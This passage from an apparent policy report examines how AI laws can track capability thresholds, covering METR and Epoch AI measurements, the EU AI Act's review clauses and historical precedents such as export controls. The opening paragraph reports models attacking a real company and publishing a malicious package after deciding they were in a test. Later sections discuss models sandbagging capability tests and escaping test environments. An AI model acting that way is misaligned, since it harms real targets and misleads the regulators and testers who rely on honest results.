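Anthropic's incidents show the opposite mistake. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that if the internet connection was real, publishing the malicious package would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Models that have learned to suspect a test everywhere may do real damage because they think their actions have no real consequences. Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model stopped,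 but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

### Which uses of tests survive

A test result is stronger evidence when a model succeeds than when it fails. If a model breaks into a realistic network without cheating, it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, the task may have been too hard for it, the harness may have been poor, or the model may have held back. A safety framework that treats a model as harmless because it failed a set of capability tests relies on the weaker kind of evidence.

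Imperfect tests can still separate stronger models from weaker ones, especially when researchers combine many tests. METR had no reliable time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. Epoch AI pooled about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Claude Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Pooling reduces the effect of an error in any one benchmark, but it doesn't help if the strongest models deliberately underperform on all of them.

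Article 51 of the EU AI Act relies mainly on this kind of comparison, because its criterion is whether a model matches the most advanced ones. Its compute threshold is a useful backup, since underperforming on tests doesn't change a model's measured training compute. A ranking isn't enough for Illinois' audits and the state laws' safety frameworks, which work only if tests can show that a particular model lacks a particular dangerous ability. The evidence that tests can do this is much weaker.

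A regulator could check whether this premise is becoming less accurate by tracking how often outside testers disagree with the developer and how much a model's score changes when testers use a different harness or count cheating differently. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule already affected the score more than a year of progress did.

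## Who could supply the evidence: public datasets and scientific panels

METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol came from one set of test runs. If a law had used METR's time horizon, a regulator would have had to choose among the three. Several organisations publish figures relevant to the assumptions in AI laws, and governments have set up panels to interpret such evidence. A regulator that wants to rely on these figures or panels needs a way to judge them.

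### What to ask of an indicator

Leveson ties each indicator to an assumption and a planned check. When somebody else collects the data, a regulator should also ask:

- Does the figure bear on a named premise? A coding score is good evidence about hacking and poor evidence about pathogens.
- How large is its error, and does the publisher state it?
- How old is the figure by the time it comes out?
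- If the method changes, can anyone still compare this year's value with last year's?
- Does a company with a stake in the result pay for the work, supply the data or approve the text?
- Could a developer change the figure without changing what its model can do?

Some goals for public capability measurements conflict. Publishing a test lets outsiders check it, but also lets developers train on it. Adding harder tasks keeps a measurement useful as models improve, but makes old and new results harder to compare.

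The main public sources differ in what they measure and who pays for them.

| Source | What it measures | Who pays | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model database | Training compute, parameters, training data | Mainly philanthropies | As new models appear |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability, from 41 benchmarks | Mainly philanthropies | As new results arrive |
| METR's time horizons | Length of software tasks a model can complete | Mainly philanthropies, plus free computing credits from AI companies | Irregular |
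| AISI's reports | Dangerous abilities, including hacking | The British government | Irregular |
| Stanford AI Index | Many trends, mostly compiled from other sources | Stanford and outside supporters | Yearly |

### Epoch AI's two series

Epoch AI's model database is the natural source for any premise about training compute. Its values can change substantially, as they did in the sixfold revision for GPT-4.5. Its labels can change too. According to the changelog, Epoch AI redefined its confidence ratings in terms of 90% confidence intervals in June 2024, and in May 2025 it clarified which models it marks as frontier. A regulator using the database would need to keep dated copies, or it could mistake a new definition for a change in the industry.

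Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. A single benchmark is therefore unlikely to last as long as a law. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks using item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. If enough models have taken the same two benchmarks, Epoch AI can estimate how much harder one is than the other. It can then compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they never took the same test.

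Because Epoch AI estimates the models and the benchmarks together, a new result can change old scores. This is how Google fell further behind the leader between the May and June tables. But 41 benchmarks would be harder for a developer to game than one, and no single company controls them. They aren't completely independent of AI companies, since OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark in the index.

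Matching figures on two websites can also mislead, because they may come from a single measurement. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so a regulator who finds the same number in both places has not confirmed it independently.

### METR's horizons and the 12-hour example

METR has about 30 staff, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. It typically needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it does not promise to cover every important one. It published a time horizon for GPT-5 within a day of the model's release, but did not publish one for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, until February 2026. In August 2026 its tracker still had no value for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A rule that depended on this series could miss a model because METR had no time to evaluate it.

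Suppose a law had required a review once any model's 50% time horizon reached 12 hours. On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its tracker with an estimate of about 14.5 hours, as Aigazine reported, so the review would have begun. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistics, which lowered the estimate by about 17%, to 11 hours and 59 minutes. The developer could then have argued that the model had never reached the threshold, because the corrected estimate was one minute below it.

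METR (2026) explains the error in detail. Its model of success is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit a model's results. Until March its software also penalised high values of β, which made every curve a little too flat.

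Most of the available tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon. The penalty flattened the curve fitted to those results, so the curve fell to 50% at a longer task length, which raised the model's estimated horizon. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the estimate. The correction cut recent models' values by up to 20%, which also made progress look slower.

The corrected number is no firmer than the old one in other respects. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon under several assumptions that it considers reasonable or informative:

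| Analysis of the same model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Before the correction | About 14.5 hours |
| After the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treating it as perfect on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

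The model's horizon fell to nine hours even though METR had improved its results. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

The score on private tasks alone helps in checking whether a developer has gamed the result. About 15% of the tasks are public, and Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few of these that involve optimising AI software. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the answers. This is reassuring about Anthropic's conduct. METR suspects that the gap between the overall and private-task scores arose mostly because a few tasks can move the result. If so, a developer who wanted a higher or lower score would need to affect only a few tasks.

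All the corrected figures lie within METR's published range of five to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR had therefore already disclosed that the error was very large. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

METR's January revision moved values in both directions. When METR enlarged its task suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. GPT-5 would have been below a three-hour trigger in August 2025 and above it five months later, without any change to the model. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. To its credit, METR published the old and new values side by side, though it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. In August 2026, however, the tracker's answers to common questions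 still gave GPT-5's horizon as about two hours and 17 minutes, close to the old value.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of people. METR's own analysis supports part of this. It found that 80% of individual human attempts came within roughly a factor of three of a task's true length, and the rest were further off. If people outside METR's sample would take twice as long on every task, all the horizons would double. A trigger set at a fixed number of hours would then be wrong by a factor of two, but a rule based on the growth rate would be unaffected.

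The larger weakness of METR's time-horizon series is its limited relevance to most AI laws. METR (2026) estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, and neither measures danger. The series is most useful for judging whether AI is speeding up software work and AI research, and as a sign that a regulator should look more closely.

### AISI and the Stanford AI Index

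AISI's tests are much closer to what legislators worry about. AISI measures models' hacking ability directly, studies chemical and biological risks, and tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025. The government funds AISI, so it doesn't need companies' money, but it does depend on ministers and on companies' continued cooperation.

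AISI keeps many of its tasks private, which makes them hard to train on but also hard for outsiders to check. It publishes much of its work as separate studies, so its results are hard to compare over time. A regulator would need to know whether AISI had kept the tests the same before treating the shorter hacking lag it found in July 2026 as progress by open-weight models.

The Stanford AI Index is a poor alarm because it comes out only once a year. At METR's four-month doubling time, time horizons would grow eightfold between editions. The index also draws on other organisations' data, including Epoch AI's, so it can't serve as an independent check on those organisations. Its breadth makes it better for a scheduled review, where a legislature wants an overview and can tolerate figures several months old.

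### A capability test for the EU

The EU has the clearest need for an indicator, because Article 51 defines its strictest tier by comparison with the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out how to make that comparison with benchmarks. It is one of the six Joint Research Centre studies, none of which states the Commission's position. Its scope did not include whether the method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

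They want benchmarks that are widely accepted, general, public, cheap to run and not yet saturated. As a rough guide, running one should cost no more than $1,000 or take one skilled person no more than three days. They propose six:

- MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge with ten-option questions;
- GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions;
- the most difficult level of MATH;
- HumanEval, which consists of short programming problems;
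- a subset of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real software;
- a subset of MLE-Bench, in which it builds machine-learning systems.

Principal component analysis combines the scores by finding the weighted sum on which the models differ most. The regulator first collects benchmark scores for a wide range of models. It puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average score and dividing by a measure of its spread, and then calculates the weights. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, the sum can be read as a measure of general capability.

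Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models and the first four benchmarks. With scores written as fractions, the result was:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A regulator then picks a reference model, and that model's score becomes the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example. It scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four tests, which gives a combined score of about 0.98 with these rounded weights and 0.99 with the exact ones.

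Nine of the 33 models reached that threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52 and did not reach it, although its training compute was almost four times the EU's compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83 with considerably less training compute than the EU's threshold. The trial was only a demonstration, but it shows that the Act's capability definition and its compute presumption can classify well-known models differently.

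#### How steady is the score?

The ranking changed little when Hobbhahn and colleagues added noise, dropped benchmarks or removed models. Dropping any one benchmark left more than 95% of model pairs in the same order. But a legal threshold needs more than a stable ranking. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. By the formula, a gain of 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, or about three more correct answers out of 198, would have put it in the strict tier.

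The weighted sum also captured only 69% of the variation between models, so two models with equal totals can have quite different strengths. A regulator interested in biology would have to look at biology separately.

The trial shows the danger of careless testing. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, repeatedly hit its token limit before answering and finished third from last, below a small Llama 2 model. Hobbhahn and colleagues point this out and suspect that their table has other faults. One possible fault is the same Llama 2 model's MATH score of 73%, well above GPT-4o's 48%. They estimated a few missing entries statistically, which might explain the score. In a real classification, such errors would decide who had legal duties.

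#### Saturation and the six-month cycle

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose dropping a benchmark once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. Following this rule literally would mean dropping benchmarks late. They thought HumanEval was plausibly saturated by May 2025, but the three best scores in their table were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%. If a few of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, good models may never get within a point of 100%. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the maximum in such cases, which makes saturation partly a matter of judgement.

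By late 2026, at least three of the six benchmarks are suspect because of their age alone. HumanEval and MATH date from 2021 and GPQA Diamond from 2023, so all three are at or past the end of the one-to-three-year lifespan that Epoch AI considers typical. The best GPQA Diamond score in the trial was 72%, but by the end of 2025 both OpenAI and Google had reported scores above 90%. The other three benchmarks came out in 2024, and Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought MMLU-Pro might be close to saturation. Age is only a guide, but a regulator that had adopted the list in 2025 and left it unchanged probably couldn't use it to tell the best models apart now.

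They expected this, and recommend revising the benchmarks, threshold and testing instructions every six months. The reference model would change too. In February 2025 they used GPT-4o, but by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. Only two of the 33 models would have qualified, instead of nine, if the reference had been o1-preview, an early version of o1.

Each revision would also create a new scale. A score of 2 under one set of benchmarks has no fixed relation to a score of 2 under the next, so the EU would know which models were in the tier but couldn't use the scores to measure progress. Epoch AI's method of linking benchmarks could help, though it would allow old scores to change.

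#### Deliberate underperformance

A developer might want a low score to avoid the strict tier. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower the score, and would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch violations. They would specify exactly how to run each test. If the regulator got a much better score using the methods a company said it had used, the regulator's score would count. They also mention keeping test questions hidden, and they expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would see them.

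That last deterrent is reasonable for a product on sale but weak for a model used only inside a company. The safeguards also address only cheating by developers, so they don't cover a model that recognises the test and holds back on its own.

A model that scores below a threshold on MMLU-Pro (65%, as an illustration) would skip the remaining, more expensive tests. This saves money but makes cheating easier, because a developer would need to deliberately lower only one result, on a public benchmark, instead of six. Any early exit has this problem unless the regulator spot-checks the models that take it.

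#### The neighbouring studies

Several of the other Joint Research Centre studies address assumptions about things other than compute. One is about a model's reach as a source of systemic risk. Another is about when a modified model has changed enough to count as new, which matters for companies that build on open-weight models.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025) proposes the indicator that comes closest to measuring danger itself. It combines a capability trigger with tests for particular risks, such as hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. To save money, only models above a capability threshold or intended for high-risk uses would take these tests. This is sensible, though it could miss a specialised model with modest general scores. Safety benchmarks are the most relevant indicator, but the paper acknowledges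 that they are still in development, and they are less ready than the other indicators.

### Panels and what they can demand

Datasets can't interpret themselves or ask a company for missing figures. Four public bodies might do some of this.

| Body | Task | Access to non-public data | Who must answer its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Advises the AI Office and warns it about particular models | Can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider | Nobody has to act; the Commission may |
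| International AI Safety Report | Summarises research on general-purpose AI | No power to demand any | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel | Summarises evidence for governments each year | No power to demand any | Nobody, though governments discuss its report |
| CAISI | Tests models and develops standards for the US government | Through voluntary agreements with developers | Nobody |

The EU panel has the most legal weight. It has 60 places, and the AI Act requires its members to be independent of AI companies. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a reasoned warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the strict tier. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or place it in that tier.

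This power would complement rough public data. A borderline estimate, such as Epoch AI's for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, could be a good reason for the panel to request the actual figure.

The Commission doesn't have to act on the panel's alerts, and those alerts are about particular models rather than the premise behind a rule. The panel can warn that one small model is dangerous, and it can advise the AI Office on how to classify models in general, but Article 90 has no procedure for an alert that training compute has stopped being a good guide to capability.

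The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They assess the evidence without recommending policies, so legislators with different goals could use the same account of the facts. The report relies mainly on published work, so it has the same gaps as the datasets above. Shorter updates between editions reduce the delay in reporting new evidence.

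The UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The United States voted against the appointment of the members in February 2026, so the panel can't count on that government's help to get information from the companies that build most frontier models. But its members come from all regions, which could make its findings harder to dismiss as one bloc's view.

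CAISI has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can test models itself and has a working relationship with the American developers, but it belongs to the Department of Commerce. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the department renamed it and shifted its focus towards standards, national security and competitiveness. An administration can redirect it again. If a state law such as California's depended on CAISI's findings, a change of federal policy could cut off the evidence without any decision by California.

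### Figures that only developers have

Independent sources still depend on the companies whose models they measure. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release under an unpaid agreement that gave it API access over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. OpenAI had similarly reviewed METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator therefore can't treat the published text as fully independent, although these terms don't prove that anyone softened a finding.

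Companies have also begun publishing their own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The 46% rate implies a 50% time horizon of very roughly three hours, whereas METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was 11.3 hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes gaps like this as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He is probably right about messy research tasks, and METR has long warned that its own tasks are cleaner than most jobs. OpenAI's figures are more relevant than METR's to a premise about AI speeding up research. But the benchmark could be the better guide for a premise about hacking, since a well-defined task with a clear result may be close to real hacking.

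Company figures could be biased in either direction. A developer that expects new duties has a reason to understate its progress, while one that is courting investors has a reason to overstate it, so a regulator can't apply a standard correction. Companies also choose their own tasks and definitions. Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody can compare the two. OpenAI itself argues that the law should require AI companies to track and publish such indicators.

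According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has also proposed a simpler measure, the perplexity of its base models, which have finished only pre-training. Perplexity expresses loss as a number of choices. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The measure has no pass mark that every model could eventually reach, and it follows directly from the scaling laws. But values are comparable only if companies use the same text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. Perplexity also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning and inference, which account for a growing share of capability. And since companies rarely release their base models, outsiders would have to trust the companies' numbers.

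Every public data series also lacks unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised one estimate of the company's rate of progress from 1.7 to 1.9 times its earlier rate. The change is small relative to the uncertainty, but only someone with inside access could have found it.

METR had that access for its autumn study of Anthropic. In a summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that Anthropic's redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Anthropic said it removed information that could help rival developers. That is a legitimate reason to withhold it from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator bound to secrecy.

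## Evidence from past reviews: what happened when rules were due for updating

Even when evidence shows that a rule's premise has failed, the rule stays the same until someone with the power to amend it acts. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold but has no date for reviewing it. In California, the Department of Technology is scheduled to review the state's definitions, but it cannot change them.

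### The clauses in force

| Clause | Who must act | When | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The Commission, by amending the threshold | "When necessary" | Technological developments | The threshold stays at 10^25 |
| EU AI Act, Article 97 | The Commission, by reporting on its power to amend | By about November 2028, then every five years | Not specified | The power renews itself unless Parliament or the Council objects |
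| EU AI Act, Article 112 | The Commission, by reviewing the Act | Yearly for banned practices and high-risk uses; by August 2029 for the whole Act | Findings of the AI Board, member states and others | The text stays as it is |
| California SB 53 | The Department of Technology, by recommending new definitions | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | Recent developments, scientific literature and accepted standards | The definitions stay as they are |

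Article 51(3), in Holistic AI's copy of the Act, lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change. It doesn't define when a change is "necessary", so the Commission decides both when to consider one and whether there is enough evidence to justify it.

The clause can also justify either lowering or raising a threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold meant to cover models with a given capability, while larger training runs are a reason to raise one meant to cover only the leading models. Two officials with the same data could recommend opposite changes unless they first agreed which models the strict tier should cover.

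Article 51(3) sets no deadline, so anyone suing the Commission for failing to update the threshold would first have to prove that a new one was necessary. By contrast, an EU law on biocides required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had breached its duty. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017.

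Article 97 of the AI Act sets the conditions for using the power, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, restates them. The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Either can revoke the power at any time. A new threshold takes effect only if neither objects within three months, and either can extend the three months to six. It can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

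So a new threshold could be in force within three to six months of the Commission adopting it, though deciding to start the update is slower. Three to six months is quick for legislation, and slightly less than the seven months the fifth developer took to match o1.

Article 112 sets review dates, but the yearly review covers only the banned practices in Article 5 and the high-risk uses in Annex III. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and has the power to amend it. The drafters could have required a yearly review of the compute threshold too, but they left it to the general evaluation due in August 2029, more than five years after the Act was adopted.

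Maldonado prefers the EU's approach because the Commission can amend its threshold, whereas SB 53 "requires only annual reassessment". She is right that the Commission has more power, since California's department sends its recommendations to the legislature, which can ignore them. But the department must state publicly each year whether the definitions still work, and the Commission has no such duty.

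California's list of considerations may favour keeping the current compute threshold. The department must follow a federal definition where one exists and is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its present threshold of 10^26 operations, the department would have a reason to keep that number even if evidence about the models no longer supported it.

### The EU threshold, 2023 to 2026

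The EU's 10^25 figure dates from 2023, when negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models. Unlike the American threshold, it was low enough to cover a model already on sale, GPT-4.

The European Commission wrote in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that in December 2024 "a handful of companies" were developing systemic-risk models, and that training one cost tens of millions of euros. It accepted that the number of companies might change, and said that the AI Office would continuously monitor technology and the industry and that the Commission might update the threshold. By mid-2025, twelve developers had trained such models, so the description was quickly becoming outdated.

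The Commission then appeared ready to act. On 30 July, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would use a European AI Board meeting on 18 September to tell member states about its plan to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption that their model is dangerous.

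The alliance was unusual because Bengio is one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of AI. Its members may have wanted different things. A government trying to help local companies needs the number to go up, but a scientist who thinks compute is a poor guide to danger might want a different measure or a better way to make exceptions.

Guidelines that the Commission published the same month already let a provider contest the classification by showing, from its model's capabilities, that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

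That October, the Commission's research centre published a study on how to keep the number current. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Their proposal would have added the schedule for reviews that Article 51(3) lacks, but the Commission was not obliged to adopt it.

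By April 2026 the plan had stalled. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months, and the rules would become enforceable in August. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between adapting the rules to the market and keeping the law predictable for companies.

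A company that begins a long training run reasonably wants to know which duties will apply at the end of it. The Commission could provide that predictability by announcing changes well in advance, so the concern is a stronger reason for a regular timetable than for leaving the threshold alone.

Parliament and the Council could have settled the matter in the Digital Omnibus, but they made 43 amendments to the AI Act and left Article 51, which contains the threshold, unchanged. This fits the Commission's preference in July 2025, reported by Bertuzzi, to keep the threshold out of the wider simplification of EU digital law. The Commission could change the number without new legislation.

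In mid-November 2026 the threshold was still 10^25. The AI Board, one of the bodies that might press for a change, met on 18 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the meeting covered a review of technological developments, AI literacy, market surveillance and driverless vehicles, among other subjects, but mentions no item on the threshold. The review of technology may have touched on compute, but nothing suggests that the threshold will change soon.

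The scientific panel met five days later and discussed starting work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The compute threshold was not among these topics, though the Commission invited members to suggest others. The Commission had appointed the members only in June 2026, so the Act had no panel of expert advisers during the 2025 debate or when the plan stalled in April.

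The panel has been quicker to respond to incidents. After a special meeting on 9 October, it contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped their test environments. This is sensible, because such incidents are more urgent than an ageing threshold. But if they keep happening, the panel may never get around to reviewing the threshold.

The political mood had also changed since 2025. Uuk describes an open letter in which three European organisations, two members of the European Parliament and a group of researchers argued that systemic risk had shifted sharply that year because new models had dangerous hacking abilities. They called for full enforcement of the existing rules and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report about compute. Raising the threshold at that point would look like weakening the law.

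A tenfold increase could also take Google, Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai out of the presumption, unless they have trained models above the new threshold that have no published estimate. By Epoch AI's published estimates, only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the nine leading developers of June 2026 had trained a model above 10^26. The Commission could still designate the other companies' models individually, but that would add to the AI Office's workload, and reducing that workload is one of the main reasons to raise the threshold.

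### What the EU did update

The EU can change AI law quickly when delay would cause visible problems. The AI Act's drafters assumed that technical standards for high-risk systems would be ready before the duties began. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Without the standards, companies would have had little guidance on how to meet the duties.

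The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. It postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. A premise had clearly failed, and a fixed date forced lawmakers to respond, but they responded by delaying the duties. As of October 2026, only one of the standards had appeared.

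The omnibus also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In the recitals, the European Union notes that Article 112(1) requires it to keep the banned practices under review. This is the closest the Act has come to a review clause leading to a stricter rule. But the reason given for the ban is the widespread use of such systems, which might have led to the ban even without a review clause.

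### A computer threshold that rose 95-fold

In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed environmental, health and safety regulation in the United States. They found few programmes that committed in advance both to revising their rules as knowledge improved and to producing that knowledge.

American export controls on powerful computers are the closest precedent for a compute threshold, because they also used a number of operations to identify dangerous technology. The controls measured a machine's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In November 1997 Congress required companies to notify the government before exporting any computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to around 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. Officials could then object to the sale.

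The president could raise the level by sending Congress a report justifying the change and waiting 180 days. President Clinton announced the first increase in July 1999. His administration planned to review the levels about every six months and largely kept to that timetable.

| Date | Speed requiring notice (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 2,000 | |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 3.3 times |
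| February 2000 | 12,500 | 1.9 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.2 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

Each change loosened the controls. Companies had a strong reason to press for these changes, because ordinary products kept crossing the threshold. Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, at the end of August 1999, after Clinton had announced the first increase but before the 180-day waiting period had ended. The G4 was fast enough to fall under the existing controls, and Apple made an advertisement that showed it surrounded by tanks. Congress later cut the waiting period to 60 days.

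Faster hardware explains only part of the increases. If computer speeds doubled every 18 months, they would have grown about sevenfold between November 1997 and January 2002, but the threshold rose 95-fold. Some of the rise made up for a threshold that was already low in 1997, at 2,000 MTOPS. Officials were also allowing exports of larger machines with many processors, which was a policy change as well as a response to technology.

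Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, thought the whole approach had failed. In December 2000 they published *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. One of their main objections was that a buyer could link many smaller computers, each below the threshold, and get the performance of a controlled machine. Raising the threshold could not fix this, because the controls were based on the premise that dangerous computing required a single fast machine, which was no longer true.

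The government had nevertheless raised the threshold three times in the previous 18 months, and it raised it twice more after the report, but it did not replace the MTOPS measure until 2006. Frequent updates kept the rule tolerable for exporters without addressing the auditors' objection. A regulator that adjusted an AI threshold every year could likewise keep its rule tolerable without fixing the measure, if capability increasingly came from inference or distillation.

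### Air quality: five years on paper

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common pollutants. Since 1977 the law has required it to complete a thorough review of each limit at least every five years. An independent seven-member scientific committee advises the agency, which must explain any important difference between its proposal and the committee's advice. The agency has to base the main limits on health and can't consider the cost of meeting them.

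As written, this is much stronger than Article 51(3), because it has a date, a committee and a stated purpose. The EPA still often missed its deadlines. It made decisions on its ozone limit in 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015 and 2020, an average of about eight years apart. It set a limit for lead in 1978 and didn't issue a new one until 2008, when it decided the old limit was far too weak and made it ten times stricter.

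Lawsuits forced many of the reviews. The Act lets private citizens sue the EPA for missing a deadline set by law. The Missouri Coalition for the Environment sued over the lead review, and in 2005 a federal court ordered the agency to finish it by 2008. The American Lung Association had earlier sued for a decision on fine particles, which the EPA issued in 1997.

Most changes since then have tightened the limits, as researchers found harm at lower levels of pollution. But in 1979 the EPA relaxed its limit for ozone and related pollutants from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million, and in 1993 and 2020 it kept the ozone limit unchanged.

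The committee's advice doesn't bind the EPA. In the ozone review that ended in 2008, the committee recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million, and the EPA chose 0.075. It lowered the limit to 0.070 seven years later. Administrations can also weaken the advice. In 2018 the EPA disbanded a panel of specialists that was helping the committee review particle pollution.

The law's deadlines were therefore useful mainly because outsiders could enforce them. If the EPA had been free to review its limits "when necessary", the Missouri campaigners would have had a much harder case. California's yearly deadline is closer to the Clean Air Act's in this respect, but a court could at most make the department report, and couldn't make legislators change the definitions.

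### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is an international treaty limiting chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments signed it in 1987, when scientists were still establishing why a hole was forming in the ozone over Antarctica. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

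Article 6 required the parties to assess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. They had to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, to have the evidence ready when governments met. The panels covered technology and economics as well as atmospheric science, so governments could learn at the same time how much damage the chemicals were doing and which ones industry could replace.

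The parties acted faster than the treaty required. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The parties made further adjustments in 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2007, mostly to tighten the limits, while allowing exemptions for some uses such as asthma inhalers.

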